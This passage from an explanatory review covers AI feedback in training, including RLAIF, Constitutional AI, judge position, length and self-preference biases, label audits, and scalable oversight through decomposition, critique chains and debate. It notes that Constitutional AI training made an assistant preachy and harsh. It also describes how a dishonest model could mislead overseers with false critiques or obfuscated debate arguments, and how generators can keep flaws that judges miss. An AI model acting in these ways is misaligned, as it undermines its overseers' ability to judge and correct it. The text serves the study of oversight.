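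People's labels can also improve the model's labels on other items. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the prompt for each comparison included up to eight examples retrieved from a trusted set, with notes on each example's type of task and what a good answer needed. A careful label can then guide the model on many similar comparisons, whereas a label for a routed item corrects only that item. But a mistake in an example can also spread to many comparisons.

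## Comparisons generated by models

In most routing schemes, a model labels most comparisons and people label the rest. Developers can also have a model label every comparison and leave the other steps of RLHF unchanged. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### From two probabilities to one label

To get a comparison, the developer writes a prompt with instructions, the user's request, two outputs numbered 1 and 2, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The model's next word should be "1" or "2". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can read the probabilities of these two and rescale them to add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues used these probabilities as the label because a verdict of "1" or "2" looks the same whether the model is 55% or 95% sure.

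To cancel out a model's preference for one position, Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders of each pair. Suppose the model gives output A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The label for A is then

(0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7

A model whose scores depended only on position might give 0.8 to whichever output came first. Output A would then get 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, and the average would be 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference.

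A label of 0.7 is a soft label, while a hard label would record only that A won. With a hard label, the penalty is the usual −ln(p), where p is the probability that the reward model gives to A being preferred. A soft label divides the penalty between the two outcomes:

penalty = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7, which means that A scores about 0.85 higher than B. It rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 0.73 if A scores 2 points higher. A reward model that is that overconfident about a close call therefore gets a larger penalty than one that scores A and B equally. With a hard label, the penalty for a 2-point gap would be only 0.13, and it would keep shrinking as the gap grew.

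Letting the model reason before it answers usually makes its choices more accurate, but it makes the probabilities less useful. By the end of the reasoning, the model has normally named a winner, so the probability of the matching answer is close to 100%. In an early experiment at Anthropic, researchers therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the ideal gap between the two scores is only 0.41. Clamping discards any information about which cases were clear, but the trained model gave more extreme responses without it.

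Larger models agree with people more often. Lee and colleagues tested three models on pairs of summaries, and the largest matched the human choice 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Human labelers agreed with one another on 73–77% of comparisons in the same dataset. The largest model's score isn't directly comparable with that range, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeler was confident, which are presumably easier.

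### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first experiment to use RLAIF. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, called a constitution, and a model applied them in two stages.

The first stage produces good answers for a new model to imitate. The researchers took a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then had it criticise each answer under one of the principles and rewrite it, repeating this four times with a randomly chosen principle each time. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Its critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advises against it. The researchers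 trained the new model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them using a randomly selected principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting soft labels, and the rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

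The reward model was trained on 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, still made by people, and 182,831 comparisons of harm made by a model, which were 57% of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts and the example critiques that showed the model what to do, and the process started from a helpful model trained on human labels.

Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human harm labels. It also explained its objections instead of giving evasive answers. But the human and model labelers had followed different instructions. The human harm labels came from an earlier project that had asked only for the more harmless answer, which tended to reward evasion. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that weren't evasive. The result therefore doesn't show that the model judged harm better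 than people did.

Too much training made the assistant preachy. It became harsh towards users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They argue that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. It is, but a lot still depends on how the model interprets a word like "wise".

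### Testing model labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues had used both human and model labels, so Lee and colleagues compared the two directly. They took a small model that had learned only from example answers, trained copies of it with either human labels or labels from a much larger model, and had people evaluate the results.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | Model labels |
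|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | n/a | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the starting model's | n/a | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks could easily be due to chance, and people who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference. On harmlessness, model labels did significantly better. Combining human and model labels did not improve on human labels alone.

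The labeling model doesn't have to be larger than the generator. When the two were the same size, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, even though labelers of that size matched human choices much less often than the largest labeler did. This is consistent with the earlier point that a reward model can learn from very noisy labels if the errors mostly cancel out.

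Lee and colleagues also tested a direct version without a reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities and then rescaled. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a rating of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8 give an average of 7.1 before rescaling. This avoids a problem with reward models, which become less reliable as the generator's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. The judge was never trained on those answers. People preferred the direct version's summaries 60% of the time over those from the ordinary version with a judge of the same size. However, the judge has to rate every answer the generator produces in training, and the generator can learn to exploit the judge's quirks directly.

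### What the early gains depended on

Two papers from 2024 found problems that had not shown up in these comparisons. Both used models that are now far out of date, so their numbers are weak evidence about current judges, but the mistakes they describe are still possible.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Sharma, Keh and colleagues, found that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model to make the comparisons than to write the example answers. A common recipe at the time was to train a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons from GPT-4, which was much stronger. The second step often raised the model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But a model trained only on answers written by GPT-4 did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's comparisons after that brought little or no further gain.

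The test should have favoured the comparisons, because the model that made them also judged the final results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the comparisons failed to help because the weaker model rarely wrote an answer as good as GPT-4's. Training on comparisons can only reinforce the better of the answers compared, while a demonstration can show the model an answer it would never have written. They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback, since people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one. The experiments also measured how well models followed instructions, not whether they behaved safely. A developer that has the strongest model can't train it on demonstrations from a better one.

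The second paper, *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), found that model labels can make answers more appealing but less accurate. The researchers trained a chatbot at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, on comparisons from GPT-3.5. Human evaluators preferred its answers to those of the version without this training, with a win ratio of 58.13%. But the share of answers they found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.92% to 58.33%.

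The judge had rewarded detail and style. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained chatbot gave it but added a long and partly inaccurate description of the poem. Li and colleagues checked samples of the labels and found that the judge had chosen correctly on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, about as often as a coin toss. Satisfaction fell most on text classification and information extraction, by 15 points each.

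The overall drop amounts to 11 answers across 240 test prompts, which could be due to chance. But the chatbot's average score on four standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4, by the middle of the training run. To fix this, the researchers gave the judge correct answers, which people or existing datasets could supply, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The judge's accuracy on those questions rose to 80% or more, and satisfaction after training rose to 65%.

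### Rubrics and judges that reason

By 2026, RLAIF had become a standard part of training. Developers used to take a model's judgment from the probabilities it gave to two answer words, but Lambert reports that they now more commonly let the model explain its reasoning and then choose. Some have trained models just to judge, but these aren't widely used because the leading general models already get a lot of training in judging.

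Rubrics have extended AI feedback to tasks such as scientific reasoning, where answers are hard to check automatically. In one format that Lambert describes, a model reads a science question with an ideal answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria carry positive weights of up to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. For example, if a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 and a mistake worth −2, an answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the mistake earns 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 of 9 possible points. The generator trains on this score. The rubric makes the judge's task narrower and its verdict easier to check, but an answer loses no points for an error that no criterion mentions.

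A reward model can also write a critique before it gives a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write several critiques of each answer, each with a rating from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of answers only if the one that people had preferred also had the higher average rating. They then trained the model to write critiques like these, and later to score an answer using its critique. The resulting model was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than ordinary reward models and model judges.

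This method still relies on human comparisons to decide which critiques to train on. If people preferred the wrong answer, the pair stays in the training data when the model's critiques agree with them, but the filter removes critiques that correctly favour the other answer. The reward model can therefore learn to explain human judgements well without learning to correct them.

In some recent training, a judge model gives hints instead of scores. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judge model checked the coding agent's work against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. The agent then learned to produce without the hint what it would have produced with it.

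### The mix of human and model labels

Few developers have published exact counts, as Anthropic did in 2022. According to Lambert, models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear how far they have replaced people in making comparisons. In academic experiments, model labels work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA's published training methods mix human comparisons from the labeling company Scale AI with feedback from models.

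Lambert adds that companies' best practices are opaque and that nobody has studied the right balance across a broad range of tasks. Public evidence doesn't show whether companies that keep paying for human comparisons do so because these give them finer control over their products, because they work better on difficult tasks, or because the companies haven't tested doing without them.

### Position and length

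Position bias varies widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was still off by 8 points.

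A judge can be repeatable and still be biased, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In this test, two judges each gave nearly the same verdicts when they saw the same pairs again in the same order, yet both had position biases above 10 points.

Position matters more when the outputs are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of about the same length, written for the same news articles. Reversing the order of the summaries changed which one the judge preferred in 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the direction of the bias.

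The same model can have little order bias on one task and a strong one on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from neutral in Norman and colleagues' test on answers to general questions. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

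Averaging over both orders turns most of these cases into labels near 0.5, which do little harm, but the reward model learns little from them. Zarei and colleagues did better by letting the judge call two summaries equal and making it consider each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. However, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), combining verdicts from both orders lowered three judges' accuracy by 7 to 11 points on a benchmark designed to mislead them.

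The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. In the news experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths varied freely, and 57% after the researchers made the lengths nearly equal. But a longer summary may win because it contains more of the article, so bias may not explain all of the preference for longer summaries.

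*Judging the Judges* separated the two explanations by padding answers with filler. Three judges preferred the padded version, one was roughly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter one. When one answer was shorter because it had been cut off, every judge usually chose the complete one. Trained reward models also differ. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer ones were 8 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was concise. Developers can't assume that a judge favours long answers, and a correction designed for one judge might make another worse.

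### Preference for their own answers

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Because some models write better answers than others, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the list of grading criteria.

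Precise criteria don't prevent self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether solutions to programming problems would pass particular tests, which a computer could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from an unrelated model. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a rubric.

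A judge model may favor its own answers because they are its own, or because it repeats the mistakes it made when writing them. For example, a model that misunderstands a programming problem will write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes counting only the extra preference that a judge has for its own wrong answer over an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. Errors that the judge and generator share are still a serious problem for oversight, but hiding the author's name or style wouldn't fix them.

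*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style altogether by having ten models choose requirements for a story from a shared list and then rate one another's choices. Judges that didn't know who had made a choice no longer favored their own, but judges did give higher scores to choices labeled as their own, even when the label was false. Ansari and colleagues, on the other hand, found that revealing who had written medical answers slightly weakened self-preference. Hiding authorship is easy, so developers might as well do it, but it clearly isn't enough to eliminate self-preference.

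A more useful precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the generator. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

### What people still do

People write or at least approve the rules, and they decide what to change when training goes wrong, as Bai and colleagues did when their assistant became preachy. They also provide calibration labels, trusted labels on a sample of items that developers use to measure a model judge's accuracy.

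The sample has to come from the task in question. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another. The sample also has to be large enough to look at each kind of item separately. Li and colleagues' judge was right on 59% of all comparisons. Because they had checked 500 pairs in each main category, they could also see that it was fairly good at open questions and useless on multiple-choice ones.

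Raw agreement with people can flatter a judge, because two labelers who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two outcomes are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a lower kappa, around 0.5, for judges with 85% agreement on one benchmark. This is probably because their agreement figure left out the pairs that people had called ties, including the judges' mistakes on them.

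Some checks on a model judge need no human labels. If the judge's verdict changes when the two outputs are swapped, the verdict must be wrong in at least one order. But a judge can also be consistently wrong, and only someone who knows the right answer can detect that error.

That is the purpose of an audit. Suppose 1% of a model's labels are wrong and an auditor checks 300 at random. If the auditor recognises every error, the chance of finding none is

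0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

This looks reassuring, but on difficult items auditors miss errors for the same reasons that labelers do. If the auditor recognises only three errors in ten, each check has a 0.3% chance of revealing one, and the chance of finding none is

0.997^300 ≈ 0.41

To reduce this to 5% again, the auditor would have to check about 1,000 labels. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 labels can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong only if they would have recognised every error. If they recognise three in ten errors, the error rate could plausibly be more than 3%.

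Developers can find more errors in an audit by checking the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose all the errors are among the 5% of items where the judge's verdict depended on the order of the options, so that one in five of those labels is wrong. An auditor who recognises only three in ten errors would still have a 6% chance of finding one with each check of these items, and would find none in 50 checks only about 5% of the time. The same audit would find nothing if the errors were among the items on which the judge was confident in both orders, so some checks should still be random.

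More checks help only with errors that the auditor has some chance of recognising. The figure of three in ten could mean that the auditor has a 30% chance of spotting any given error. It could also mean that the auditor always spots 30% of the errors, such as wrong dates, and never spots the rest, such as subtle security holes. The chance of a clean audit is 41% in both cases, but in the second the auditor could check every label in the dataset and still miss 70% of the errors.

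## Checking the help itself by decomposition, repeated critique and debate

Some critiques are as hard to judge as the output itself. For example, a critique of a function might be that an attacker could use a link to reach a password file. A labeler who doesn't know how the function handles links can't tell whether this is true, and a longer explanation from the critic may be wrong too. Researchers have proposed splitting such tasks into parts that a person can judge, having models critique the critiques until the remaining point is easy to judge, and having two models argue opposite sides for a person to judge.

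### Splitting a task into parts

In decomposition, people or a program divide a hard task into subtasks, and divide those again until each is easy to judge. Leike and colleagues propose training a model on the easier tasks, then using it to help labelers judge the harder ones. For example, a labeler judging a report on ways to slow climate change could start from the answer to a narrower question, such as how much reducing food waste would help.

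In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used this method to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined 10–13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. This continued until one summary covered the book, usually after four rounds.

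Labelers wrote and compared summaries at different levels, and judged each summary only against the text the model had just read. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. This saved a lot of time, because a labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

To test the model, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Its summaries often read like lists of events and were, on average, much worse than the labelers' own.

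Errors built up from one level to the next, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. One passage of *Pride and Prejudice* mentions a request for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it reported a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level sees only the summary, so they would mark a new summary as accurate even if it repeated this mistake. If each round passed on 95% of its facts correctly, 0.95^4, or about 81%, would still be correct after four rounds.

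The labels probably got worse at higher levels too, because labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on every level did no better than training on only the lowest two, and Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. They suggest letting labelers consult the original text when a summary is confusing, but they didn't try this, partly because their models could process only short texts.

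Some tasks are hard to divide. Resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book will miss it even if every labeler does well. A bad division can also leave out the question that matters, as happened with the malicious link in the gardening conversation.

### Critiques of critiques

The labeler who couldn't judge the complaint about links might be able to judge a reply to it. Suppose another critique replies that the function replaces every link with the real path, and quotes the line that does so. A further critique objects that this line comes after the security check. The labeler now only has to find out whether the line runs before or after the check.

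Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier in this way. They gave 32 annotators with university degrees 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of Chinese exam. Some annotators answered the questions directly. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others read two critiques along with the original answers, then gave their own answer. The last column of the table shows a majority vote among people who had each written a critique.

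| Exam | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but people at the later stages could also draw on more of other people's work. A critique of critiques requires five contributions: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. A vote among three critiques of the same two answers also requires five, and it did nearly as well. The extra level of critique added between 0 and 4 points, or at most two or three questions out of 64. Most of the improvement seems to have come from having people criticise the answers.

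The annotators then judged the work of two Qwen models on harder questions. Without help, they answered 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English ones correctly. Across the two subjects and two models, their accuracy averaged 62.1% when they read a pair of the model's answers, 64.5% when they also read its critiques, and 64.1% when they read its critiques of those critiques as well. Adding the critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases.

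People learned something from models that outperformed them at the task, but there is little evidence that a longer chain of critiques helps. The models also had no incentive to mislead anyone. A model with an incentive to get a bad answer accepted could write a false critique and then a false defence of it.

### Debate

In debate, a model can earn reward by exposing its opponent's false critique. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

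In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a person should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches, prices or other things that might matter, because each debater picks the strongest reply available and a single line of argument is enough to decide the winner.

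After training, developers can use the models' answers without holding a debate. They can also train a reward model to predict people's verdicts, so that people don't have to judge every debate. All of this assumes, as Irving and colleagues state, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it isn't, training will reward whichever model is more persuasive.

Their main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems and check solutions. Suppose a model claims that every number on a long list is prime. If the list contains 91, one objection refutes the claim, because anyone can check that 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose instead that Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000. The true number is 168, but Bob has no equally short objection that proves her wrong.

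Bob can still win a longer exchange by asking Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range. Alice might claim 95 primes below 500 and 74 above. If the total is false, at least one of these numbers must be false. Bob challenges the 74, since the correct number is 73, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

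A judge who checks one proposed proof at a time can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who watches a debate between perfect players can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people aren't reliable algorithms.

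Later work suggests that the judge wouldn't need to read much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, the judge has to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The judge still has to be right about those bits, and experiments are needed to test whether people are.

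### Debates before human judges

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories, using quotations from the text. Crowdworkers had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments, chose better judges and gave them five minutes per judgement, but the arguments still didn't help.

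*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made the same comparison for claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people's answers about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate.

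| Questions | Compared with | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judges can read the text briefly | Quotations only | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Stories, judges can't read the text, people argue | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, judges can't read the text, models argue | One adviser | 80% | 78% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | One adviser | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Scientific discoveries | Judges' earlier answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

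The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. In the other three, debate did significantly better, but each comparison has a weakness. The difference in the second row is only just significant (p = 0.04). In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers chose the debate judges partly by how well they had done with a single adviser. In the experiment on discoveries, people may have improved just because they read more about the topic. Their accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this isn't evidence that the benefit carries over.

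Debate looks good in some of these comparisons because a lone adviser can mislead judges so often. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. The models of 2023 were much worse at defending wrong answers, which partly explains why debate between them had no advantage. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), which *Confirmation bias* summarises, judges agreed with a single AI adviser more often as the adviser got stronger, so their accuracy fell. Debate did better than the single adviser there too.

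The results also depend on why the judge needs help. When debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, an honest debater can win by quoting the right sentence, which the judge can use without much skill. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the quotations, as it did for the crowdworkers with 90 seconds, and a model can supply quotations without a debate. This fits the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where selected evidence helped labelers but two opposing arguments didn't.

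Debate is harder to use when the judge can see everything but lacks the ability to understand it. A labeler may have a whole proof on the screen and still not know whether it is valid. Quoting the proof adds nothing, so the debaters have to lead the labeler to a step simple enough to check. If models become more capable than labelers, labelers will face this situation most often. None of the debates in the table tests it cleanly, because the judges in the last two rows lacked facts as well as expertise. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of reasoning tasks and found limited benefits, according to Wen and colleagues.

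### Arguments too tangled to refute

Bob won the debate about primes because Bob could count the primes in each half. Suppose instead that Bob has good reason to think the total is wrong but can't count either half. Bob then has to guess which claim to challenge. A wrong guess leads to a part of the range where Alice's numbers are correct, and Bob loses. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is

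0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it, even if the honest debater knows there must be one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The possibility of such arguments is a serious objection to debate because it doesn't depend on any weakness of the judge.

One response is to restrict debate to questions where the honest side can always make its case with a manageable amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes methods that do this and require the judge to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. This saves labelers' time, but the methods work only for arguments that people could verify in full if they thought about them for long enough.

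*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each step a 90% probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the flaw. Alice can challenge any of his estimates, but she can't tell which one to attack, so on average she gains nothing by doing so.

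In a longer argument with 1,000 steps, Bob would have to estimate each step at about 99.9% to reach a similar conclusion, and a judge can hardly tell 99.9% from 100%. The method's guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. It is unclear how many of the arguments that labelers need to judge are stable.

### Judges who already trust the model

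Developers don't deploy models that are wrong half the time, although such an adviser is a convenient opponent for debate. Labelers usually know that a model is right most of the time, and they have often already seen its answer. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this more realistic situation. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was right on 75% of them, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

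In one experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. Neither group was more accurate than the model. Reading the arguments made people more cautious. After the conversation, those who had read them raised the odds they gave the model's answer by a factor of about three on average, compared with about five for the others. They were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

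In the other experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a better list might have helped more.

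Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. People probably found support for some detail in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion. Ten people who researched the same questions without any AI were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this result may be due more to those two than to the method, but it gives no sign that seeing the answer helped.

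A labeler may be biased even if nobody shows them the model's answer, because they can often guess what it would be. Debate doesn't remove this bias either, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), in which 369 people read a debate about the culprit in a story and decided which side to believe. *Confirmation bias* recommends testing new methods against a simple alternative in which the judge just reads the model's answer and its argument for it. In mid-2025, its researchers knew of no public experiment in which people using a more elaborate method had beaten this alternative with a modern frontier model.

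### Finding the real flaw

Most experiments measure only whether the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. But a judge can reject a flawed solution because of a false objection. The label is then correct, but training rewards the critic or debater for making a false objection. To detect this, researchers need to know what is wrong with each solution.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides this information in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some questions on law and surgery. Each dataset contains long solutions that are either correct or have errors, which the dataset locates or describes. Researchers can use the datasets to check whether a judge who has watched a debate or read a critique can name the real error.

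Some of these models also showed the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured between noticing a flaw and stating it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the first error. On medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician named it in 34%.

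The hardest items were flawed arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts found it in 26%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. Experts also described the errors so differently that some of the low scores may reflect disagreement more than failure. But debates and critiques will often produce flawed arguments for correct conclusions, and a labeler who already agrees with the conclusion has little reason to look for a mistake.

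## Whether oversight holds as models surpass their labelers

Developers use critiques, evidence, routing and debate in the hope that people with help can supervise models whose work they couldn't judge alone. The claim that this will still work as models improve depends on five premises:

- Checking an output stays easier than producing it.
- The helper improves as fast as the generator.
- The helper reports the flaws it detects.
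- People can tell good help from bad.
- Labels stay reliable when developers train a model against them.

Small failures multiply. Suppose a helper detects 90% of the serious flaws in a generator's outputs and reports 80% of those it detects, and labelers accept 80% of its true reports. The share of flaws that affect the labels is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58

plus whatever the labelers find by themselves. The generator loses nothing by producing the other 42%, so training won't remove them.

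### Checking and producing

Mathematics gives the clearest support for the idea that checking work stays easier than doing it. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified in November 2026, was too long for anyone to read. Programs checked its steps, and people only had to judge whether it proved the right statement. Trębacz and colleagues see a similar advantage in code, where writing a correct change often takes a broad search, but showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-chosen guesses and tests. OpenAI's code reviewer found many known issues with little computing power, and giving it more mostly reduced its false alarms.

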